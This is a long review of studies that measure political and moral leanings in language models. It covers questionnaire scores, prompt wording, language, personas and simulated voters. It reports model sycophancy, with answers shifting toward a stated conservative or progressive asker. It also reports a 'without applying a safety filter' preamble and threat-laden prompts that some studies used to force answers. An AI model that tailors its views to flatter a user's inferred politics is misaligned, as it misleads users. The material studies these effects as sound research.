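| GPT-3 Babbage (small) | 6.87 | 4.32 | 3.23 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci2 | 4.03 | 1.48 | 1.23 |
| GPT-3 DaVinci3 | 4.03 | 3.42 | 2.77 |
| PaLM | 3.88 | 2.75 | 2.77 |

All four were furthest from the liberals. The researchers also used data from 7,226 American and 478 South Korean students, and PaLM came closest of all to the Korean conservatives, at 0.90. The researchers suggested that the training data might have a slightly conservative bias.

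Random answering could also explain why a model looks conservative on the MFQ. A model that answers at random looks moderate on the political questionnaires, but on the MFQ it produces a flat profile, which resembles that of conservatives. Suppose liberals average 4 on care and fairness, 2 on loyalty and authority, and 1.5 on purity, while conservatives average 3 on everything. A model that picks numbers from 0 to 5 at random will average about 2.5 on each foundation. If distance is the sum of the absolute differences across the five foundations, the model is 5.0 from the liberals and only 2.5 from the conservatives.

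This could explain much of the result for Babbage, the smallest model in the table. It explains less about DaVinci2, whose scores were fairly even but still highest for care and fairness and lowest for authority. The two check items might have helped settle this, but Abdulhai and colleagues reported no results for them.

Kirgis tested 21 newer models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, the latest from 2025. The test was the Moral Foundations Vignettes, which Clifford and colleagues published in 2015, rather than the MFQ. The vignettes are one-sentence scenes, and in each one someone violates a single moral foundation. In a loyalty scene, an employee jokes with competitors about how badly his company did last year. In an authority scene, a girl takes the car after her curfew against her father's orders. The model rates how wrong the behaviour is from 0 (not at all) to 4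 (extremely). Kirgis used 116 scenes and compared the models' ratings with those of a nationally representative sample of Americans.

The models ranked the kinds of violation in roughly the same order as people did. But on average they rated violations of care, fairness and liberty as more wrong than the Americans had, and violations of loyalty, authority and purity as less wrong. The largest gap was on loyalty, where OpenAI's models gave especially mild ratings. For almost every company, the larger and more capable models were further from the human average, in the liberal direction. Meta's, DeepSeek's and xAI's models stayed closer to the human average.

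Kirgis calculated most scores by averaging ten answers, but for xAI's models and most of OpenAI's, multiplied the three most likely ratings by their probabilities and added the results. The printed formula doesn't rescale those probabilities to sum to one, so it would make these models look slightly too lenient. That can't account for the overall trend, which also appears in Anthropic's and Google's models. A more serious limit is the single human sample, which is about ten years older than the models.

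*Mapping the Moral Foundations of Machines*, published by Oliver, Crawley and colleagues in early 2026, reported a similar pattern. They put 90 vignettes five times to the public chat versions of GPT-4, Claude, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Grok 3, Mistral and DeepSeek V3. All six rated care and fairness violations as worse than violations of the binding foundations, by between 0.53 points (Grok) and 0.93 points (Claude) on the 0 to 4 scale. The study had no human comparison group. People also rate some kinds of violation as worse than others, so an unknown part of those gaps would appear in an ordinary American's answers. Kirgis's comparison is therefore better evidence that models differ from the public.

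### Morals in other countries

An American baseline can't show whether a model's answers would be unusual in Nigeria or Japan. Münker gave the MFQ-2 to six open models, one small and one large from each of the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, and compared their answers with survey data from 19 countries. Each model answered 50 times as a person from each country, so the results show whether a model can depart from its default answers when assigned a nationality, rather than what those defaults are.

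Münker concluded that assigning a model a country mostly fails to make it answer like people from that country, and that the models flatten moral differences between countries. The published figures support this less well than the paper's text suggests. In significance tests, the assigned country made a detectable difference to between 21 and 34 of the 36 items in five of the six models, and to only two items in Mistral 7B. A detectable change can still be too small or in the wrong direction, and checking this requires measuring how far the models' answers are from those of real respondents.

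Münker describes these distances as mean differences between human and model answers, but they must measure something else, because two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can differ by at most 4 and the table includes a 4.79 for Mistral 7B in the role of an Egyptian. At best, the order of models and countries is usable. Qwen 2.5 7B came closest to the human answers, with an average of 0.82, and Mistral 7B was furthest away, at 3.49. Japan was the hardest country to match, at 2.97 across all models.

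In *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models*, Aliah Zewail and colleagues asked GPT models to estimate how the average person in each of 48 countries would score on the six moral foundations of the MFQ-2, then compared the estimates with a survey of 93,198 people. The models overestimated some values, especially care, and underestimated others, especially purity. A conference abstract by Zewail, Figueroa and colleagues (2026), *Do AI Systems Accurately Estimate Moral Diversity Around the Globe?*, also covers 48 nations and reports that the estimates were less accurate for non-Western societies than for Western ones, particularly in the Middle East.

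These are errors about other people, and a model could make them whatever its own default answers were. They are in the same direction as the default profiles, though, with too much weight on care and too little on purity. Possible causes are that the models' own tendencies affect their estimates and that the training text contains little from the countries concerned.

Oliver and colleagues point out that researchers dispute whether the original MFQ measures the same thing in every country.

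### Principles against verdicts

If a model rates fairness as extremely relevant to right and wrong, it ought to condemn a student who copies a classmate's exam answers. Nunes, Almeida and colleagues tested this kind of consistency in *Are Large Language Models Moral Hypocrites?* (2024) by giving models both the MFQ and 68 vignettes in one conversation. They ran each model 200 times, half with the MFQ first and half with the vignettes first. GPT-4 produced 189 valid runs and Claude 2.1 produced 158, while Gemini Pro and Llama 2 rarely or never produced a usable set of answers. Seven of GPT-4's discarded runs failed the check item about doing good.

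They first used Cronbach's alpha, a measure of internal consistency with a maximum of 1, to check whether answers to questions about the same moral foundation rose and fell together from run to run.

| | MFQ | Vignettes |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.74 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.46 | 0.91 |

Apart from Claude on the MFQ, the models were about as consistent as people within each test, but their MFQ scores barely predicted how they judged the vignettes. In people, the five MFQ scores explain 17% to 38% of the variation in how severely they judge each type of vignette, and the score for the matching foundation always helps predict the judgment. The scores explained only 4% to 10% of the variation for Claude and 1% to 6% for GPT-4. Five unrelated scores would explain about 3% by chance in samples of this size. The matching foundation was a significant predictor only for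 purity in Claude and loyalty in GPT-4, and Claude's purity score also predicted its judgments of every other type of vignette.

Nunes and colleagues call this hypocrisy, but the design can't quite support that conclusion because it treats each run of a model as a separate person. People who differ on fairness usually have lasting differences in outlook that show up in both tests, whereas runs of GPT-4 come from the same model and differ through random token choices and question order. Suppose that in every run GPT-4 gave fairness a high score and condemned every cheat, with a little random variation in both. Its principles and verdicts would agree perfectly, but the correlation across runs would still be close to zero.

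Two models are too few to show whether models with higher loyalty scores on the MFQ also judge disloyalty more harshly. A better test would compare many models, as Jung and colleagues do.

Both tests also have the model pick numbers from a fixed scale, so the mismatch can't come from comparing multiple-choice answers with free text. If the mismatch is real, it is a failure of convergent validity, because two tests of the same foundations don't agree. It would then be unwise to treat profiles from the two tests as interchangeable, which affects any comparison between Abdulhai's results and Kirgis's. The study didn't test ecological validity. Rating a scene from 1 to 5 is a different task from advising a user who has cheated, and either test, or neither, might predict that advice.

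### Foundations inside the network

All the evidence so far consists of models' answers, and a model could produce plausible answers by repeating phrases that tend to go together. In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) looked for the foundations in the models' internal computation. They studied seven base models from the Llama, Qwen and Mistral families and the post-trained version of each.

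A language model processes text in a series of layers, and at each layer it represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, called an activation. Yu and colleagues fed the models about 200 vignettes per foundation and about 200 in which someone merely breaks a social convention. For each layer they then calculated

direction(care) = average activation(care vignettes) − average activation(convention vignettes)

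and did the same for the other four foundations. If the model represents care as something distinct, new texts about care should lie further along this direction than other texts do.

To test that, they used Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. The expected separation appeared for all five foundations in all seven base models, at whichever layer showed it best. But a single direction separated posts about a foundation from comparison texts only roughly, by 0.16 to 0.71 standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed, a post about the foundation would score higher than a comparison text about 55% of the time at the low end of that range and 69% at the high end, compared with 50% by chance.

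This structure was already present before post-training. Post-training made care more distinct in Llama 3.1 8B and purity more distinct in Mistral 7B, but it made all five foundations less distinct in Qwen 2.5 7B.

The researchers also steered each model by adding a multiple of one foundation's direction to its activations while it answered the MFQ-2. In 68 of 70 combinations of model and foundation, the score for that foundation rose steadily as they added more of the direction and fell as they subtracted it. So these directions help produce the answers.

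This makes it harder to dismiss questionnaire answers as arbitrary picks from a list, but it doesn't show that a model holds the values in question. Any system that can summarise an argument about treason has to distinguish disloyalty from bad manners, whatever it would answer on the MFQ. Steering shows that researchers can raise or lower a score, but not which score correctly describes the unsteered model.

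### From a moral profile to politics

Yu and colleagues also tested the link to politics directly by steering all 14 models away from authority and towards care, a difference that goes with liberal views in people. On each measure in a separate questionnaire about general values, 10 or 11 of the 14 models shifted as the theory predicts. But when the models rated their own politics from very liberal to very conservative, only four moved towards liberal, while four didn't move and six moved slightly towards conservative. The paper's main text describes the effect on ideology as reliable, which these figures don't support. A single self-rating is a crude measure, and post-training may teach models to avoid giving one. Still, this is the closest thing to an experiment on whether a model's moral profile drives its stated politics, and most models didn't shift as predicted.

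Oliver and colleagues found that progressive politics and an emphasis on care and fairness went together, but their design was weaker. After each round of vignettes, they asked the model to summarize the political ideology in its own justifications, and 21 of the 30 summaries were progressive. All six models put care and fairness first, so the study had no model with a conservative profile for comparison.

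A profile high in care and low in loyalty can also have causes that aren't political. Developers train models to avoid harmful output, which could raise care scores by itself. Kirgis suggests this is why models that judge care violations harshly also tend to judge purity and authority violations harshly, which the theory doesn't predict. Developers also train models to be honest, and many loyalty scenes set loyalty against honesty. Kirgis says this may explain the mild ratings on loyalty, though nobody has tested it.

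Endorsing a moral foundation also doesn't determine someone's position on a particular issue. One of the care items in the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) is that it can never be right to kill a human being, and opponents of abortion may strongly agree with it. Supporters and opponents of immigration can both appeal to fairness.

The MFQ is weakest on economics, where the political questionnaires gave their most consistent evidence of a left lean. Apart from the item on inheritance, it has almost nothing about who should get what. The MFQ-2's equality and proportionality scales cover this much more directly, but Yu and colleagues average them back into a single fairness score, in which a preference for equal incomes and a preference for rewarding hard work cancel out.

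## How far the score moves when the test or the asker changes

Researchers have tested the reliability of political questionnaires by asking the same questions while changing the wording around them, the answer format, the language and who appears to be asking. Rewording often changes how far a model leans, but usually not in which direction. The direction can change, however, when the user claims to be a conservative Republican.

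### Forced answers, free answers and paraphrases

In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) found 12 earlier studies that had given models the Political Compass Test, ten of which used prompts meant to force a choice among its four options. They then showed ten models the propositions and options without telling them to pick one. Zephyr and three of the four GPT models never gave a valid answer, and even the most compliant model, a version of Mistral 7B, gave one only 76% of the time. In a sample of 100 invalid replies, only 6 refused to answer, while 95 stressed that the model couldn't express an opinion and 63 gave arguments for both sides, which the test can't record.

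Prompts designed to force an answer worked on some models but not others. They ranged from a plain instruction to answer only with the label to a warning that the user would otherwise lose their job and their grandmother would die. GPT-3.5 gave valid answers at least 81% of the time, while GPT-4 gave almost none. Llama 2 followed the plain instructions but not the prompts with threats.

Röttger and colleagues worded the opening question in ten ways for the two models that answered most reliably. Mistral scored (−3.6, −5.2) when the prompt asked for its "perspective" and (−6.0, −3.5) when it asked how the model "perceives" the propositions. GPT-3.5 ranged from (−1.5, −1.9) to (−3.2, −4.4). Both gaps are about three points, more than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the Compass website's 2020 chart. However, these are the two most distant of the ten results for each model,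 so a typical rewording has a smaller effect. Both models stayed in the libertarian-left quadrant under all ten wordings.

The researchers then asked the same two models to take a clear stance in free text, for example in a blog post. GPT-3.5 mostly agreed with 19 of the 62 propositions in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed with them in free text, and Mistral did the same on 23. Neither model switched from mostly disagreeing to mostly agreeing on any proposition. A general tendency to disagree in free text would explain this better than a change in political position, and 79% of a hand-checked sample of 200 free-text answers expressed disagreement. The tendency still affected the political result, since about two thirds of the changes on economic items went from left to right.

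### Which answers survive rewording

A model can respond to some statements consistently and to others inconsistently. In *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024) tested for consistency on 239 statements from voting advice applications in seven European countries, all translated into English. A model passed on a statement if its answer stayed the same across three paraphrases and when the answer labels were swapped, and if it gave the opposite answer to a negated version and to a version with the opposite meaning.

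Each answer also had to be clear across 30 samples, meaning that the 95% confidence interval for the agreement rate contained neither 45% nor 55%. If a model agrees 20 times out of 30, the interval runs from about 50% to 83%, which includes 55%, so the answer fails. With 24 agreements, the interval starts at about 66%, so the answer passes.

For comparison, six students answered 50 of the statements in four versions. The scores below are Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance. A consistent respondent scores near 1 on paraphrases and near −1 on the reversed versions.

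| | Paraphrase | Negation | Opposite meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.90 | −0.69 | −0.65 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.89 | −0.36 | −0.34 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.65 | −0.30 | −0.25 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.60 | −0.10 | −0.12 |

Llama 2 70B handled paraphrases as well as people did, but it was much more likely than people were to give the same answer to a policy and its negation. Questionnaires with items worded in both directions rely on respondents reversing their answers when the wording is reversed.

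Ceron and colleagues then used only the statements that passed every test. The medium-sized and large models favoured environmental protection, a larger welfare state and a liberal society. Llama 2 13B, Llama 2 70B and GPT-3.5 also favoured law and order, one of the few right-wing leans that researchers have found across a whole issue. The models had no clear position on migration. A score near zero can mean mixed answers or too few reliable ones. The three models that favoured law and order averaged at least six reliable statements on every issue, so their answers on migration were probably mixed.

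Kamal and colleagues tested four small models with the ten wordings from Röttger's study while varying temperature and two other settings that control how the model picks tokens. The settings barely affected the average Compass scores, but the wording clearly affected the economic scores. They then trained the models further on eight datasets, one political and one neutral for each of four tasks, such as summarisation and question answering. Based on 2,693 completed tests, they found that neutral text changes the scores about as often as political text does. Llama 3's social score, for instance, shifted significantly in all four tasks after neutral training and in three after political training.

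That comparison counts significant shifts but doesn't show how large they were. Gemma's social score, for example, hardly changed after training on neutral text (p = 0.04) but changed clearly after training on political text for the same task, so content may matter more than the counts suggest. Still, if neutral text can change a Compass score at all, the test measures something besides political opinion.

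### Three hundred versions of one test

Debevc and colleagues measured how much each detail of the test matters. They used eight open models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families and varied eight features of the set-up, including the language, the instructions, the introductory text, the order of the options and the labels on them. With a persona in the prompt, these features allow 134,400 combinations. They drew 300 by Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over the values of each feature, so each of the 14 languages came up about 21 times and each of the five instruction wordings about 60 times. Every set-up covered all 62 propositions.

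They then split the variance of the score into two parts:

Var(C) = E_s[Var(C | s)] + Var_s(E[C | s])

where C is the score on one axis and s is the set-up. The first part is answer uncertainty, or how much the score would vary if the researcher repeated exactly the same prompt. The other part is prompt sensitivity, or how much the average score differs between prompts. Suppose the model averages −3 with a variance of 1 under one prompt, and −1 with a variance of 3 under another. The answer uncertainty is 2, the average of 1 and 3. The two averages are each one point from their midpoint of −2, so the prompt sensitivity is 1 and the total variance is 3.

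Language was one of the most influential features, often shifting the score by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. Gemma 3 12B's default economic score of −2.73 would stay on the left after a shift of that size, but a score of −0.5 might not. The wording of the instructions and the order of the options also mattered. Storing the model's parameters at lower precision had little effect in the larger models.

One of the optional introductions told the model to accept each statement's premise "without applying a safety filter". When models wrote out an answer before choosing an option, this introduction raised agreement with a claim of racial superiority by 1.32 steps on the four-step scale. It also raised agreement that astrology explains many things by 1.20 steps, so the models were probably agreeing more with whatever they were shown rather than revealing hidden racism.

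### Why temperature zero hides uncertainty

Researchers often set the temperature to zero to make a test repeatable, but this can also make an undecided model look certain. Take a single question scored +1 for agreement and −1 for disagreement, with two wordings (the figures are made up):

| | Agrees, wording A | Agrees, wording B | Answer uncertainty | Prompt sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1 | 60% | 40% | 0.96 | 0.04 |
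| Temperature 0 | 100% | 0% | 0 | 1 |

The total variance is 1 in both rows. At temperature zero, a researcher who uses only wording A gets agreement on every run and may conclude that the model has a firm view, while someone who uses only wording B concludes the opposite.

Debevc and colleagues saw the same trade-off in the four largest models. Total variation stayed roughly flat between temperatures 0 and 2, while uncertainty moved from one part to the other. The effect was strong in Qwen and weak in Gemma, whose probabilities were already concentrated on one answer. Röttger's team ran all its tests at temperature 0, which may have exaggerated the differences between wordings. The result also fits Kamal's finding that temperature barely changes the average score, because the average can stay the same while the split changes.

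Letting a model write before it chooses doesn't reliably bring its score closer to the centre. In English-only tests, turning on Qwen's reasoning mode made its scores vary less between prompts but was also associated with scores 0.33 points further left economically. The two modes used different sampling settings, so reasoning may not be the only cause. The reasoning version was 1.91 points further left than direct multiple choice, based on only 12 matched prompts per model. The two models Röttger tested moved right economically when they answered in free text, so the direction seems to depend on the model and the instructions.

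### Language and topic

*Clash of Languages* (Amayuelas, Siatras and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of the effect of language, uses written passages rather than questionnaire answers. It tested 11 models in 16 languages on 14 topics. For each combination, the model wrote ten passages for a position, ten against it and ten meant to be neutral. A program learned to tell that model's supporting passages from its opposing ones, then placed the neutral passages on a scale between the two. If neutral passages on climate policy land nearer the supporting side in Greek than in English, the language has moved the model's "neutral point". The method doesn't label either side as left or right.

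Only 12% of the variance was systematic. Language accounted for 62% of that part, topic for 26% and the choice of model for 12%. Language therefore explained about 7% of the total variance and the choice of model a little over 1%. Almost all of the language effect was specific to a topic, so no language pushed the models in one direction on every issue.

The other 88% of the variance was between passages in the same language, by the same model and on the same topic. Amayuelas and colleagues attribute it to the phrasing of the prompts, since the split was the same at temperature zero. But the ten prompts also asked for different kinds of text and different aspects of a topic, such as mitigation for climate change, so some of the variance comes from writing about different things. The scores for individual passages are also noisy. They correlated with human ratings at 0.31 to 0.37, while human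 raters correlated with one another at 0.64. The averages the study relies on correlated better with human ratings, at 0.51 to 0.77.

The models shared much of the language pattern. Each model's pattern correlated with that of the other ten at 0.61 on average. Similar training text could explain this, but so could the translation, because all the models received the same translated phrases and a slightly loaded wording would push them all the same way. Ruling that out would take a second, independent translation.

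Debevc's team likewise warns against treating language shifts as evidence that a model has adopted a country's politics. That reading is more plausible for territorial disputes. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) suggests that Turkish and Greek texts may each more often support their own country's position on the Aegean islands. The nine models tested kept the same stance under four alternative ways of prompting in 118 of 216 model-issue pairs (55%).

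### Assigned politics and a task outside the questionnaire

Persona prompts move Compass scores much further than changing the language does. Gemma 3 12B's economic score moved from −2.73 to +6.94 when Debevc and colleagues asked it to play a believer in free markets, and to −7.42 when they asked it to play a Marxist.

The authoritarian-left persona worked on economic questions but not on social ones. Excluding the smallest model, 74% of the economic answers pointed left, but only 48% of the social answers pointed towards authority, where chance is 50%. Refusals can't explain this, because they made up less than 0.1% of the replies. The questionnaire may partly explain it. In one answer, Gemma 3 27B rejected a claim of racial superiority by appealing to class solidarity, which the Compass counts as libertarian although an authoritarian socialist could easily give the same answer.

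When asked to answer economic items as a centrist, Gemma 3 27B mostly gave milder versions of the same answers. Its use of the two "strongly" options fell from 61% of answers to 21%, but the share of left-leaning answers fell only from 71% to 64%.

To test whether assigning a model a political persona affects other tasks, the researchers had the models label 13,320 texts as hateful or harmless towards one of ten groups. Personas that moved the Compass score by several points changed the average probability of the "hateful" label by at most 0.13. In a smaller test on the sentiment of 30 debate topics, political personas lowered accuracy by 9 to 12 percentage points and the centrist persona lowered it by about 3.

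Debevc's team plans to examine in a later version of the paper whether models with more left-wing default scores also label hate speech differently.

### Who appears to be asking

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to give the answer the user seems to want. If this affects political questionnaires, a model's default answers may depend on who it infers the researcher to be. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, Törnberg and Schimmel tested this in April 2026 with six models from five developers and 30,990 responses. They changed only a sentence before the question, such as "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question."

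The main results come from the 500 Pew poll questions on which Democrats and Republicans differed most. For each model, the researchers counted how often its answer was closer to the Democrats' answers than to the Republicans':

| Stated asker | Closer to Democrats (range across models) |
|---|---|
| None | 70–77% |
| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% |

The conservative asker lowered the share by 28 to 62 percentage points, and all six models ended up closer to Republicans on most questions. On the Compass, every model except GPT-4o crossed to the right of centre. An asker who claimed to be a university researcher auditing AI changed the share by no more than five points.

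Törnberg and Schimmel report that the shift to the right was eight times as large as the shift to the left. They argue that models already answer as if the default asker wants a left-wing answer, so a progressive asker adds little. A ceiling effect could produce much of the same asymmetry. At the midpoints of the ranges in the table, the default share is 73.5%, so it could rise by at most 26.5 points. The progressive asker raised it by 15.5 points, or 58% of the possible rise. The conservative asker lowered it by 45 points, or 61% of the possible fall. The two shifts are almost the same size by this measure, but the conservative asker has the larger effect on the odds, dividing them by about seven while the progressive asker multiplies them by about three.

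The ratio of eight comes from another measure, the average change in the distance between a model's answer and the answers of Democrats or Republicans. The ratio is unstable because its denominator, the leftward change, was only 0.010 in the first run and averaged 0.000 over four runs. The distance also can't fall to zero when a model picks a single option, because voters' answers are spread over several.

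Törnberg and Schimmel discuss the ceiling and say it fits their account. Models that leaned further left by default moved further right for the conservative asker, with a correlation of 0.80. They take this as evidence that the models were adapting to the asker rather than obeying an instruction to sound conservative. But such a correlation would also appear if every model answered as a conservative would, because they would all end up in a similar place and those that started furthest left would have moved furthest. With six models, the correlation also falls just short of conventional significance.

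More direct evidence comes from a follow-up on the 30 most partisan questions, in which the researchers asked each model which answer the asker wanted to hear and then asked for its own. With no asker described, the models picked the Democratic answer as the one the asker wanted 75% of the time and the Republican answer 11% of the time. The Democratic share rose to 87% for a progressive asker and fell to 19% for a conservative one.

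This shows that the models connect the default prompt with Democratic answers, but the reason is less clear. A model that treats an answer as correct may also select it as the one the asker wants. When the researchers asked the models to describe the default asker, 94% of the replies mentioned someone like a researcher, pollster or academic. The models rated that person's politics at 3.9 on average, just below the midpoint of a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative).

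The models keep most of their default lean when the asker is described as an ordinary person, which suggests that the lean doesn't come mostly from pleasing a left-wing academic. On the same 30 questions, their average distance from Democratic respondents was 0.26 with no asker described, 0.25 for a student doing civics homework, 0.29 for either an "ordinary American" or a retiree, and 0.72 for a conservative Republican.

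The wording of the conservative sentence may also exaggerate the effect, because a model could read "As a conservative Republican" as a request to play one. In the study's cleaner test, the asker is a researcher at a think tank, either the conservative Heritage Foundation or the progressive Center for American Progress, and neither sentence asks for a partisan answer. The models still shifted, though less, and again they shifted more towards the right. So sycophancy clearly affects these answers, but the evidence that it creates the default left lean is weak.

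### Does the model matter more than the wording?

In the audit of 26 models on the Compass, SapplyValues and 8Values, however, differences between models explained more than 90% of the variance in scores across several wordings of the prompt. This suggests that rewording seldom makes one model score like another.

That percentage depends on which models and wordings the researchers compare. Suppose the models' average scores have a variance of 4 and the wordings add a variance of 0.25. Differences between models then account for 4/4.25, or 94%, of the total variance, even though a change of wording typically moves a score by about half a point. If the models' average scores were closer together, the percentage would be lower, even if each model were just as sensitive to wording.

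The result also covers only rewording, so it doesn't contradict the large effect of a conservative asker or the findings of *Clash of Languages*, which changed the language and measured written passages against each model's own arguments. Questionnaire scores can rank very different models consistently under one type of prompt and still predict poorly how any of them answers a particular user.

### Repairing the test

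The simplest fix is to average the score over many prompts. If a score has a standard deviation of 1.5 points between prompts, the average over 300 independent prompts has a standard error of about 0.09 points. This takes little computing time when researchers read the answer probabilities directly. Debevc's team used about 40 hours of processor time for this. But the average still depends on which prompts go into it. If half the askers are conservative and half progressive, the result may be a central score that neither group would see. Törnberg and Schimmel therefore recommend reporting separate results for different askers.

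Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, give the model more context instead. Their example of the problem is Llama 3.1 8B, which answered no to "Innocent individuals have no need to fear state security measures" and yes to a longer sentence with the same meaning. In their method, the prompt contains 60 political questions with the answers of one real person, and the model predicts that person's answer to the next question. The people were 192 candidates who won seats in the Swiss parliament. For each question, the researchers calculate

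bias = average predicted probability of yes − share of people who said yes

If the model gives yes an average probability of 0.75 and 55% of the politicians said yes, the bias is +20 percentage points. The results for seven questions about values were:

| Post-trained model | Correct predictions | Average size of bias (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64.1% | 28.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.9% | 9.4 |
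| Llama 3.1 405B | 88.8% | 5.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 65.8% | 30.8 |

Always guessing the more common answer would be right 61.6% of the time. Haller and colleagues report that their method is more stable across paraphrases than asking the question alone. It also gives a clear human benchmark, but it measures how well a model predicts other people's answers. A model that predicts every politician's answers perfectly has no bias on this measure, regardless of its answers when a user asks the question without context.

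The method also gets usable replies from base models, which ordinary questionnaires measure badly. When predicting the politicians' answers on whether it is best for a child when one parent stays at home, Llama 3.1 70B overestimated agreement by 21 points before post-training and underestimated it by 26.5 points afterwards. But the base model predicted only 22% of these answers correctly, so its overestimate may have little to do with politics.

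Another repair deals with refusals. Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, adapted item response theory, a method from exam scoring that places respondents and questions on the same scale. They collected free-text answers to 105 statements, and a second language model sorted these into four levels of agreement or "prefer not to answer". They first estimate the probability that a model avoids a question:

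P(avoid) = exp(α(θ − β)) / (1 + exp(α(θ − β)))

Here θ is the model's position on the scale, β is the position at which the probability of avoidance is 50%, and α is how sharply the question separates models. With α = 1.5 and θ one unit above β, that probability is 82%. (The paper prints a minus sign in the denominator, which would give impossible probabilities.) A separate calculation estimates left or right slant from the remaining answers, allowing some questions to count more than others.

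To calibrate the scale, the researchers trained left-wing and right-wing versions of GPT-3.5 and a small Llama model. They concluded that the ordinary versions often avoid political questions rather than take a side. A forced-choice test would make that avoidance look like an opinion. But the calibration treats 105 answers from each of six models as if they came from 630 separate respondents, although repeated answers from one model are far more alike than answers from different people. The slant result also leaves out avoided questions, so a model that avoids only the topics on which it leans right would look more left-wing than it is.

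Avoidance may be less of a problem in newer models. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), which separates the effect of a user's stated identity from that of a stated opinion, tested 13 models and found that refusals were rare. No model refused when the user gave only an opinion.

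## Simulated liberals and conservatives compared with real ones

Researchers use language models to play voters in simulated debates and social networks. If a model playing a conservative doesn't express the opinions that real conservatives hold, its behaviour in the simulation reveals little about them. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) therefore requires that personas in a debate meant to represent a population first reproduce that population's baseline opinions. Researchers usually check this by giving personas a questionnaire that real liberals and conservatives have already answered. Models mostly get the direction of the difference between the two groups right, but their simulated partisans tend to be more extreme than real ones and too similar to one another.

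### Silicon samples

Argyle and colleagues made the best-known optimistic case for simulating voters in 2023, using OpenAI's GPT-3. They took respondents from the American National Election Studies (ANES), a long-running academic survey, and turned each person's record into a short first-person backstory with details such as race, age, party and ideology. GPT-3 then completed a sentence about how that person had voted, producing what the researchers called a silicon sample. In this sample, Donald Trump won 43.2% of the 2016 vote, against 47.7% among the real respondents. Across three elections, simulated and real votes correlated at 0.90 to 0.94. The match was poor only for independents who leaned towards neither party, a harder test because everyone else's backstory named a party.

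Argyle and colleagues also tested whether GPT-3's answers were associated with each other as people's are. They gave it eleven of a respondent's real answers and had it predict the twelfth. The strength of association between answers differed from the human figure by only 0.026 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. But eleven of every twelve answers came from a real person, so this doesn't show that a persona answering a whole survey on its own would have a realistic mix of opinions.

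They recommended using silicon samples to try out questions and hypotheses before paying for human respondents. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) likewise argues that simulations could speed up social science by complementing human data.

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) built personas from 7,530 ANES respondents. They had GPT-3.5 rate how warmly each persona felt towards various groups, from 0 to 100, and repeated this 30 times per persona. The overall averages all fell within one standard deviation of the human ones, but the simulated partisans were exaggerated. Simulated Democrats liked liberals more and conservatives less than real Democrats did, and errors of this kind reached 10 to 20 points.

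The simulated answers also varied too little, which undermines their use in planning a study. For the usual 80% chance of detecting an increase in hostility between the parties since 2012, a researcher would need to interview 129 people based on the ANES figures, but would interview only 16, about an eighth as many, if they relied on the GPT-3.5 figures.

Bisbee and colleagues estimated how each characteristic, such as age or education, relates to each rating. In 48% of cases the simulated and human estimates differed significantly, and in about a third of those they had opposite signs. The results also changed when OpenAI updated the model. According to the line the researchers fitted, a rating of 90 in April 2023 corresponded to about 87 in July, and a rating of 10 to about 27.

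### Twelve models with one-line personas

Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, applied the same kind of check to moral values. He gave the Moral Foundations Questionnaire (MFQ) to 12 open models with 7 billion to 176 billion parameters. Each model answered in four conditions, with no persona and as a "politically and ethically" conservative, moderate or liberal person. He ran each of the 48 combinations 50 times and collected 2,400 completed questionnaires. He compared them with the three human samples that Abdulhai and colleagues had used, which came from anonymous internet users, Americans and South Koreans.

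Münker first measured how much a model's answers to the same question varied between runs:

| Persona | Average variance |
|---|---|
| None | 0.150 |
| Liberal | 0.184 |
| Conservative | 0.237 |
| Moderate | 0.372 |

He concludes that personas make the answers less consistent, most of all for moderates, perhaps because "moderate" is a vague word. But his table of variances covers only seven of the 12 models, and one of them, Qwen 72B, has a variance of 1.122 with the moderate persona. Without Qwen, the moderate average falls to 0.25 and the conservative average is 0.26. In eight of the 21 combinations of model and persona, the answers varied less than without a persona.

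It is also unclear how much variance a simulation should have. A variance of 0.237 means a standard deviation of about half a point on the scale from 0 to 5. Real conservatives vary more than that, so 50 runs of a conservative persona are too uniform to represent 50 conservatives. Münker notes that low variance isn't always desirable when simulating people.

Münker's main result is that liberal personas were closer to real liberals than conservative personas were to real conservatives. The average distances were 0.665 and 0.972, on a scale from 0 (a perfect match) to 5. He takes the difference as evidence that the models lean left, and writes that models are closer to liberal groups than to conservative ones in every combination of model and persona.

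His appendix contradicts that last claim. It lists each persona's distance from the liberals, moderates and conservatives in each human sample. All 12 conservative personas are closer to real conservatives than to real liberals in all three samples. Their average distances are 0.97 from conservatives, 1.12 from moderates and 1.41 from liberals. The appendix leaves out the runs without a persona, so it can't show which way the models lean by default.

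### Leftward pull, exaggeration or agreement

A conservative persona can miss real conservatives in several ways, and each should leave a different pattern in the scores:

| If the persona | Care and fairness are | Loyalty, authority and purity are |
|---|---|---|
| is pulled to the left | too high | too low |
| exaggerates conservatism | too low | too high |
| agrees with too much | too high | too high |

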